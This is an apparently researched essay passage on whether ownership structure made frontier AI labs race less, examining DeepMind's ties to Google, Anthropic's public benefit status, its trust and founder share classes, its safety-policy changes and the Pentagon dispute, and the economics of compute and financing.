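Profit may still have mattered, because the amount at stake changed. ChatGPT threatened the search business that funded everything else at Google. In the extended Armstrong model, the financial part of Google's enmity rose sharply once it might lose customers to a successful rival. An independent nonprofit would have had no search business to defend. Ownership also determined who could decide DeepMind's response. Pichai could order the merger with Brain and later take away the separate chief executive, while a board with three outside directors might have refused both. But ChatGPT also revealed in 2022 how many people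 wanted to use a language model, and that demand would have tempted a lab under any owner.

### Would an independent DeepMind have raced less?

The best reason to think so is that Hassabis kept choosing science when he could. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, gave this view some support when he left after nearly three decades at the company, on the same day that Hassabis stepped aside. He told the New York Times that outside a public company "we might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Dean evidently thought that Google's ownership limited which research he could do.

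But Google's ownership had also sheltered DeepMind from the financial pressure that OpenAI faced, and that DeepMind would have faced as an independent company. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists explore without worrying much about revenue. When Axios asked Hassabis at Davos whether he felt pressed to make money from things like advertising, he said he felt no "immediate pressure" to do so. OpenAI was testing ads at the time and expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best models was nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do well without them because it also has chips, a cloud business and popular products.

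The founders' $5 billion would not have kept DeepMind out of that position for long. DeepMind's administrative expenses in 2021 were £1,254 million, or about $1.7 billion, so the pledges would have covered about three years if spending did not grow. If the backers had paid only about 14% of their pledges in cash, as OpenAI's donors did, DeepMind would have received some $700 million and spent it in five months. It also could no longer have offered its researchers Alphabet shares.

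After that, DeepMind would have needed a company with data centres, and the obvious candidate was Google, which it had just left. Google might have wanted exclusive rights to DeepMind's models in exchange for computing power, much as Microsoft did when it funded OpenAI in 2019. Under such a deal, DeepMind's directors could have legally refused to join a race after ChatGPT, but Google could have responded by giving its chips to the Brain team, which would have remained a separate competitor.

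DeepMind could have accepted that and stayed small, keeping its independence but probably losing its place at the frontier. That might have suited a founder who wanted above all to do science, but it fits Hassabis's stated aims less well. He has wanted to build AGI since 2010, and he wrote to staff in August 2026 that it was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Someone who believes this, and who thinks a rival's founders once double-crossed him, has a strong reason to stay in the race even with no shareholders to satisfy.

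An independent DeepMind would therefore probably have released fewer products in its first few years and felt less pressure to defend Google's search business. Once the pledges ran low, it probably would not have raced much less than OpenAI did, unless Google or another supplier had provided computing for years without asking for much in return. Google came close to doing that between 2014 and 2022, when it owned the company outright.

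## Anthropic's structure and its conduct at the frontier

DeepMind's founders needed Google's consent to change their company's form, but Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, could choose a form before they had investors to satisfy. They chose a for-profit company whose stockholders hold the whole residual claim, so Anthropic's conduct is not evidence of how a lab behaves when nobody stands to profit from it. The founders did change who appoints the directors, which makes Anthropic a test of whether people without a financial stake will slow a lab down.

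### What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors to put stockholders first, even when a decision affects people who have no contract with the company and cannot bargain with it. It expected AI to have unusually large effects on such people, from national security risks to threats to humanity.

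Delaware's law on public benefit corporations requires directors to weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but it does not change who can enforce that duty. A decision that balances the two meets the law's standard if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict, and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for six months and lost $5 billion in sales, they could defend the delay by arguing that public safety outweighed the money. They could also defend releasing the model on time, provided they had seriously considered the risk.

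To sue over the balance, stockholders need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to qualify. At the price on the first day of trading, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, while 2% of the company was more than 300 million shares. The public gained no such right. Because Anthropic has no charity for an attorney general to protect, no state official has the leverage that California and Delaware used at OpenAI.

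Being a public benefit corporation may matter most when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern. Few such companies trade publicly, and those that do, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

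### A trust that was slow to fill its seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to make Anthropic's directors accountable to someone other than stockholders. The founders wrote an early version of it into their first investment documents in 2021, but it was not due to choose a director until 2023. That year Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

The trust's first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust came to control four of seven board seats, and by elimination it also chose Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. The trust gained its majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kreps resigned in May,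 and the trust had still not replaced him in late October.

For most of 2026, the trust had chosen only half of the serving directors, although the trustees had the right to choose a majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken any tie under the company's certificate of incorporation.

The trustees could not manage the company through this power in any case. Under Anthropic's share prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The company's own documents entitle the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and it could then press its directors to object. This seems weaker than the power to block important decisions described in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a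 German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for the information they need, but Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, note that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company can sue them, as can stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, but members of the public cannot.

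The trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company. Only one of the original five remains, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Another, Paul Christiano, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees serving in October 2026 as Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may be very good at spotting a badly run company, but they would probably have to rely on others to tell them that a model was dangerous.

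### Who can remove the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment. A supermajority of stockholders could change or abolish it, and the threshold for doing so rose as the trust gained power. The threshold was reportedly 85% before the share offering.

Jesse Fried thinks this "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable. Fried told Gioino that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will push the company in some direction but stop before they provoke a revolt. Fried and Reiter therefore consider a meltdown like the one at Ben & Jerry's much less likely at Anthropic. People who want the trust to restrain Anthropic can see the investors' power to dismiss trustees as a weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

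An 85% threshold is hard to reach, though. Holders of more than 15% of the votes could have blocked an override, and the founders and employees probably held that much between them. Outsiders couldn't check the details, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops examined the structure in October 2026. The certificate of incorporation contained no override, so it had to be in the unpublished papers.

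### What the founders gained before the listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders collective voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its leaders had never had extra votes, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* repeats an estimate that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. The prospectus that Anthropic (2026) filed publicly on 26 October lists five classes of stock.

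| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, and together 49.9% of general votes | Full |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
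| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The seven founders who hold the Class F share vote it by majority. If they have no majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of its seven members for 90 days.

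The founders can normally fill three board seats, one short of a majority, but employees can help them get another. The prospectus sets separate rules for one of the trust's four directors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust appoints this director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the stock exchange allows this because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

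If the trust wanted to install a fourth director who favoured a long pause, the committee could object, and employees, many of whom own stock, could vote the candidate down. The trust would then have to find somebody they could accept, and that person plus the founders' three directors would outvote the other three. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, at least on this seat, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 to get their way against the board.

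The power to end the trust probably changed hands too. If the supermajority counts Class F votes, outside investors with 49.9% can no longer end the trust unless the founders agree. Speaking in June, before these terms were public, Fried expected fear of investors to restrain the trustees, who may now have more reason to worry about the founders.

The founders have far more at stake than the trustees. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which is roughly 1.4% of the company, or 10% for all seven. Each founder's shares were worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would still leave each with nearly $5 billion. Giving it away would not weaken their control, because Class F keeps its votes however few other shares they own.

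When the Class F share lapses, the trust will still choose a majority of the board. Directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, which would slow a hostile takeover. The structure now relies mostly on the founders' judgment but would later rely on people they have not met.

### The listing and the two big backers

The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The offer price was $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

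Investors bought the shares despite a warning in the prospectus, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". OpenAI's leaders had argued that investors needed conventional equity without a cap. Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will accept having almost no say if their returns are uncapped. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure, and a falling share price would be a harder test than a rising one.

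Amazon and Google supplied much of the earlier money. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a broker of private shares. Some of that money depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. Google began investing in 2023, and in early 2025 it held a stake of about 14%, with no votes or board seat. In April 2026 it agreed to invest another $10 billion, plus up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power and compete with its products.

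Their Class N stock gives them less formal power than Microsoft had over OpenAI, and Anthropic can use competition between two suppliers to bargain with each. But an investor can reward speed without a vote by tying payments to commercial targets. If a pause made Anthropic miss such a target, it could lose billions of dollars in new investment as well as sales, at a time when it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

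### Holding back Claude, then promising to stay ahead

Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic made Claude widely available in March 2023 and explained that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed by then.

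The delay lasted nearly a year and may have been very expensive. ChatGPT became the name most people associated with AI chatbots, and Anthropic gave up a chance at that position. Nobody can know whether Claude would have become as popular, and Anthropic in 2022 was a small company that might have struggled to serve millions of users. Still, the delay is the best early example of a lab giving up something valuable to avoid racing. The founders made the decision, since the trust had not yet chosen any directors.

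Anthropic showed a different attitude in a presentation to investors in early 2023, which TechCrunch obtained that April. The company planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This was a sales pitch, and founders raising billions have a reason to make a lead sound permanent. But they also believed a lab had to be at the frontier. Anthropic had the same ownership form in both years, but by early 2023 ChatGPT had shown how large the market was and put a rival ahead.

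Anthropic's case for competing would hold even if it did not want the profits. Anthropic believes that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not it does. Some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them, and commercial success pays for those models. A successful lab can also show that careful development is compatible with good sales, which may lead rivals to copy its precautions. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and argues that it works only for a company that matters both technically and commercially.

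Some evidence supports the last step. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within about eight months. They might have done so anyway, because governments were asking for such frameworks, but a small lab far from the frontier would probably have had less influence.

Critics reply that the argument would justify any speed, because a lab that must be at the frontier to do good has a reason to move faster whenever a competitor does. Every other lab that considers itself the most responsible can make the same argument. In the Armstrong model, an additional serious competitor also makes the race more dangerous, and Anthropic's influence has to outweigh that added danger. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus makes the worry more concrete. He describes the core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic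 expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

The reply is slightly overstated, because the argument has limits that others could hold Anthropic to. The argument supports staying close enough to the leaders to study the best models and be heard, but not necessarily being first. It also implies that the lab should sometimes trade its advantage for caution, under conditions that Anthropic's safety framework was supposed to set.

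### The Responsible Scaling Policy

That framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out increasing levels of danger and the safeguards each required. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the safeguards, the company would pause the model's training or hold back its release until it had them, whatever its competitors were doing. The policy was a stronger restraint on racing than OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause because it did not require Anthropic to judge a rival trustworthy.

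Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024. The new version specified more clearly which abilities would require stronger protection, but it was more flexible and allowed six months instead of three between some rounds of testing. The company admitted it had completed one earlier set of tests three days late.

In May 2025 Anthropic both weakened the policy and applied it. It narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required protecting models against the most sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard, with extra safeguards against helping people make biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards used some computing power and wrongly blocked some requests, but they didn't keep the model off the market.

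Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause alone. The third version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It added regular public risk reports, some of them subject to outside review, and a published plan for improving safety. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

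This is unusually direct evidence that the lab was racing and not just moving quickly, because it relaxed a published safety rule and gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. Its owners had not changed, and its founders were still in control. It also reverses the influence expected in a race to the top, since the less careful labs affected what the more careful one was willing to promise.

Anthropic's defence is partly convincing. The new condition fits the Armstrong model, in which a bigger lead allows more caution. Under this condition, Anthropic would slow down when it has enough of a lead to do so, whereas under OpenAI's Charter, OpenAI would stop when it has fallen behind. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it leads, and it could easily excuse not slowing down in a close race, which is when the model predicts the most danger. The new policy also has no provision for Anthropic to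 drop out when it is behind.

It is hard to say how much the old policy ever made Anthropic pause. The company never announced that it had halted a training run because of the policy, so for two and a half years the promise may have required little beyond testing and safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it looked likely to become more burdensome.

Changes to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's directors, who had to consult the trust first. In February 2026, the trust had chosen half of the directors, so those directors could at most force a tie. A founder gave the public explanation.

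### The limited release of Mythos

Six weeks later Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from ordinary customers. The model could find and exploit serious software flaws, and had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered it to about a dozen partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to about 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also promised $100 million in free usage.

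Anthropic gave up the revenue and attention that a general launch of Mythos would have brought. It set no date for one, and said it wanted to offer models this capable widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. The sacrifice was limited, because partners would pay for the model after using up their credits, and the announcement made Anthropic look both responsible and technically ahead. Some observers suspected that the company also lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone.

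The episode slowed deployment but not development. Anthropic's researchers could keep using Mythos, and the plan did not require them to postpone its successor. OpenAI went further that summer by pausing training. The two companies have different structures, yet both held back when a model could obviously help criminals. This suggests that a visible and immediate danger may matter more than who appoints the board.

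Anthropic presented the decision as the company's own. The trust does not approve releases, and it did not yet have a majority of the directors.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's costliest confrontation was with a customer, the US Department of Defense. Their contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In early 2026 the department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

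President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally aimed at suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that Hegseth acted under two separate laws. The lost contract was small for a company with billions in revenue. The label was much more threatening because it might have forced military contractors, who include many of Anthropic's business customers, to stop using Claude in their work.

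Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 8 April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the second law while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with most of the government but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled whether the government could ultimately impose such a label. By 29 September relations had improved enough for Amodei to appear with Trump and other AI executives at a White House briefing.

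Muchin Goldblatt uses this dispute to argue that leaders' conviction mattered more than corporate form. According to the abstract on LexBlog, Anthropic had a leader willing to absorb "existential commercial risk".

Anthropic and OpenAI were both public benefit corporations, so their legal form alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. Amodei spoke for Anthropic throughout, and the company's trust had no power to negotiate contracts. OpenAI's Foundation could have intervened if it regarded the matter as one of safety and security, but it did not.

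The comparison is imperfect, though. Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which Altman said included the same two limits. Critics doubted that the wording was strong enough, and OpenAI soon revised it. The companies may have differed over how much protection a contract needed, as well as in how much they were willing to lose. Refusing also had benefits that Muchin Goldblatt's account omits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend, and taking a stand on principle probably helped Anthropic recruit. Amodei could not have counted on either benefit when he refused.

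Anthropic's ownership form may also have helped Amodei act on his conviction. Amazon and Google could not vote him out, and the law protected directors who put the public purpose ahead of a contract. A chief executive with the same beliefs but impatient shareholders might have signed. But a founder with enough votes in an ordinary company would have had similar freedom, so this supports insulating leaders from investors more than it supports using a trust.

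The timing is a harder problem for Muchin Goldblatt's explanation. On 24 February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, and on 26 February it refused the Pentagon. The same leaders, with the same structure, yielded to competitive pressure and then resisted the government two days later. If conviction explains the refusal, it must be conviction about surveillance and weapons, because the founders' beliefs about the frontier favoured keeping up. Refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic money and exposed it to real danger, but left it free to train the next model. If it had paused unilaterally, it would have lost its place among the leading labs, which the founders consider necessary for everything else they want to do.

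Muchin Goldblatt's paper warns that governance cannot reach commercial pressure that "never triggers a formal checkpoint". The Pentagon's ultimatum required a yes-or-no answer by a deadline, so a leader could refuse it in public. Competition with OpenAI and Google involves a long series of decisions about staff, chips and launch dates, and neither a determined founder nor a majority of trust-appointed directors is likely to see any one of them as the time to refuse.

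## What frontier development costs and who can pay for it

Chips are now the most expensive decision a lab makes. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI. If only investors can supply such sums, a nonprofit lab was bound to fall behind or change its form. The accounts leave little doubt about the size of the bills, but it is less clear whether the money had to come from people who wanted a share of the profits.

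### The final training run and everything around it

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. It estimates the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. Each estimate includes electricity, networking and a share of the chips' value based on how many hours the run used them. Costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year, but were about twice as high on average, so the growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model.

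Newer data are less regular. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown only about 1.5-fold, so most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run, which rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. The latest record is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, which means the record has roughly doubled each year since then. The data cover only some models, so the true record may be higher.

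Estimates of this kind include only the cost of the chip time a run uses, but someone has to build the whole data centre first. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Final training runs are also a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only 10% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, training data generation and unreleased models. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025.

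The table, from Epoch AI, compares Anthropic's costs with those of two smaller Chinese developers. The Chinese figures come from the companies' listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, so they may differ a little from its final accounts.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
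| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, with other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | Included above | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic had $1.8 billion left from sales, less than half of what it spent on research compute. Investors had to cover the resulting $5.2 billion gap.

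### Bills that run to 2045

Anthropic's sales have since grown enough to cover most of its costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and probably would have made another in the third without the $5 billion of short-term compute it needed. Its loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year was mostly an accounting effect. Mowshowitz explains that the rising share price increased the value of notes that investors were going to exchange for stock, while Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

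Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October, and still had $131 billion of it. The listing brought in about $79 billion more before fees, based on the number of new shares Anthropic (2026) announced. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

Press figures for what Anthropic has promised to spend range from $321 billion to $901 billion, mainly because they count different things. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, gives $321.4 billion for leases signed by 30 June that had not yet started. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases, which may include some signed after June. The larger totals, which add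 purchases to leases, were $895.4 billion in the amended filing of early November and $900.9 billion in the next amendment, dated 10 November.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest of the $900.9 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts may require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it does not use.

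OpenAI has not published a comparable total. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. OpenAI's late-2025 contracts with Microsoft and Amazon total $288 billion over several years, and it has made further deals since.

The large cloud companies spend even more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected their capital spending on AI to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash their businesses bring in before the end of the year, so even they may have to borrow. Only part of this spending is for frontier research, though. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced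 frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### What donors can give

The Gates Foundation gives away about $9 billion a year, less than Anthropic's compute cost in the third quarter. Americans gave about $590 billion to all causes in 2024, according to the annual survey *Giving USA*, and religious organisations received the largest share. Four technology companies plan to spend more than that total on buildings and equipment in one year.

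The OpenAI Foundation was the largest charity in the United States at the end of 2025, with $167 billion of assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), but practically all of that wealth is a stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes breaks the figure down into $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. According to 凤凰网, it approved another $1 billion of grants over eight months of 2026, enough to run Anthropic's computers for about nine days.

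To pay for a slower lab that answered to no shareholders, the Foundation would have to sell OpenAI shares, and their price depends on investors expecting OpenAI to keep growing. If the Foundation could sell its $140.2 billion of shares without lowering the price, and kept its rights to more shares, the money would last about three and a half years at Anthropic's recent spending rate of about $40 billion a year. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has since 2023, the money would run out during the second year.

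### When a lab living on gifts would have fallen behind

Based on the gifts OpenAI actually received, the date is probably 2020, about when Altman had expected its money to run out. DeepMind had been far richer for years and had costs of about £356 million in 2017. OpenAI's work still attracted notice in those years, so a lab can be outspent for some time before it falls behind.

A lab that had received the full $1 billion pledge might have lasted until 2023. If it had spent an average of $100 million a year from 2016 to 2022, it would have had $300 million left, less than the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute alone in 2023.

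With the Gates Foundation's entire $9 billion budget every year, the lab could have kept up with Anthropic until 2026. Anthropic's 2025 costs were about $7 billion, excluding the cost of serving customers, which a lab without customers would not have. OpenAI's projected research compute for that year, however, would have used up the whole $9 billion before the lab paid any staff. If Anthropic still devotes 60% of its compute spending to research in 2026, its research compute alone costs about $24 billion a year.

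These dates are rough, but they show that giving nine times the original donors' total pledge every year would have added only about three years.

### Money from customers, lenders and governments

A nonprofit can sell its services and keep the surplus, as nonprofit hospitals do, so it does not have to rely on donations. The gap between what Anthropic had raised and what it still held in October was only about $10 billion. By this crude measure, customers had paid for nearly everything else. This suggests that a nonprofit with equally popular products might have reached the frontier with about $10 billion in donations, roughly what the Gates Foundation gives in a year.

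A nonprofit might have struggled to finance frontier development as Anthropic has. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several leading models, including their equity. A nonprofit cannot give its staff equity, so it would have to pay more in cash or lose people to labs that offer shares. Anthropic's unspent billions also help it sign contracts, since suppliers want to know that it can pay if sales disappoint. And in 2021 nobody knew how fast sales would grow. Investors took the risk because they would own part of the company if it succeeded, whereas donors would have had to accept the same risk with no financial return.

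Lenders can also supply capital without requiring a share of the profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Of that debt, $34.5 billion goes to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits when labs use more of these chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without that backing pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. At 8.5% on the full $34.5 billion, the interest would be about $2.9 billion a year. A nonprofit could afford that with Anthropic's sales but not with donations the size of OpenAI's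 early ones.

A lab that borrowed instead of issuing stock would not have to answer to shareholders, but it would still need sales to repay its debt. Borrowing could even make a pause harder, because a lab that misses its lease payments can lose its chips, while shareholders who disagree with a pause may see their stock lose value.

Governments could pay without asking for interest or profits, and a large state could afford a one-gigawatt data centre. A lab with secure public funding would have less reason to rush a product to market, but a government worried about a foreign rival might push for speed as hard as an investor would.

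### How much of the cost comes from racing

One view is that frontier work costs so much because labs are racing, though this section has so far treated the cost as something labs have to accept. OpenAI said in 2019 that it had decided to scale up faster than planned and then created a company that could pay for it.

Chip prices support this view. A lab that had kept its chip budget constant since 2023 could buy about 3.3 times as much performance per dollar by 2026. It would still have fallen behind, because its rivals' training runs, growing fivefold each year, would have become 125 times larger. The leading lab sets the frontier, so the cost of staying there depends on how much that lab chooses to spend. If every leading lab had only doubled its training costs each year from 2023, those costs would be 8 times higher by 2026, compared with 43 times higher at 3.5-fold annual growth. Progress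 would have been slower with doubling, but no lab would necessarily have lost its place.

Labs also use compute to compete with each other. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used its lead in compute as a selling point. In December 2025 Dario Amodei complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly. He said at the same event that a lab with too little capacity could lose customers to competitors, while one with too much might be unable to pay for it. Anthropic had presented itself as the careful spender, but less than a year later it had about $900 billion of commitments.

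Rivalry cannot explain all of that increase, because customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Its annualized sales rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. A company without competitors would have bought a lot of compute to meet that demand, and might also have wanted larger models because they work better. Investors also don't always reward the biggest spender. Axios reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic's restraint had impressed investors.

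Racing can make a single training run cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI probably decided against a larger run because it would have taken more time and the company was under market pressure. OpenAI's yearly research spending still rose, so the cost of one model is a poor measure of how hard a lab is racing.

Long contracts give a lab a reason to keep racing, even if it signed them because of the race. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's obligations are fixed but its customers can leave at any time. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could still afford a pause of several months, because its cash and the proceeds of the listing come to about $210 billion.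 The later bills are harder to meet without growth. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which is 1.7 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

In 2019, OpenAI could still have reduced its costs by choosing a slower plan, but a lab that chose to slow down in 2026 would have to keep paying for the faster one. The need for capital therefore explains why labs race today more convincingly than it explains racing in the period when OpenAI gave up its original nonprofit structure.

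### The price of staying a year behind

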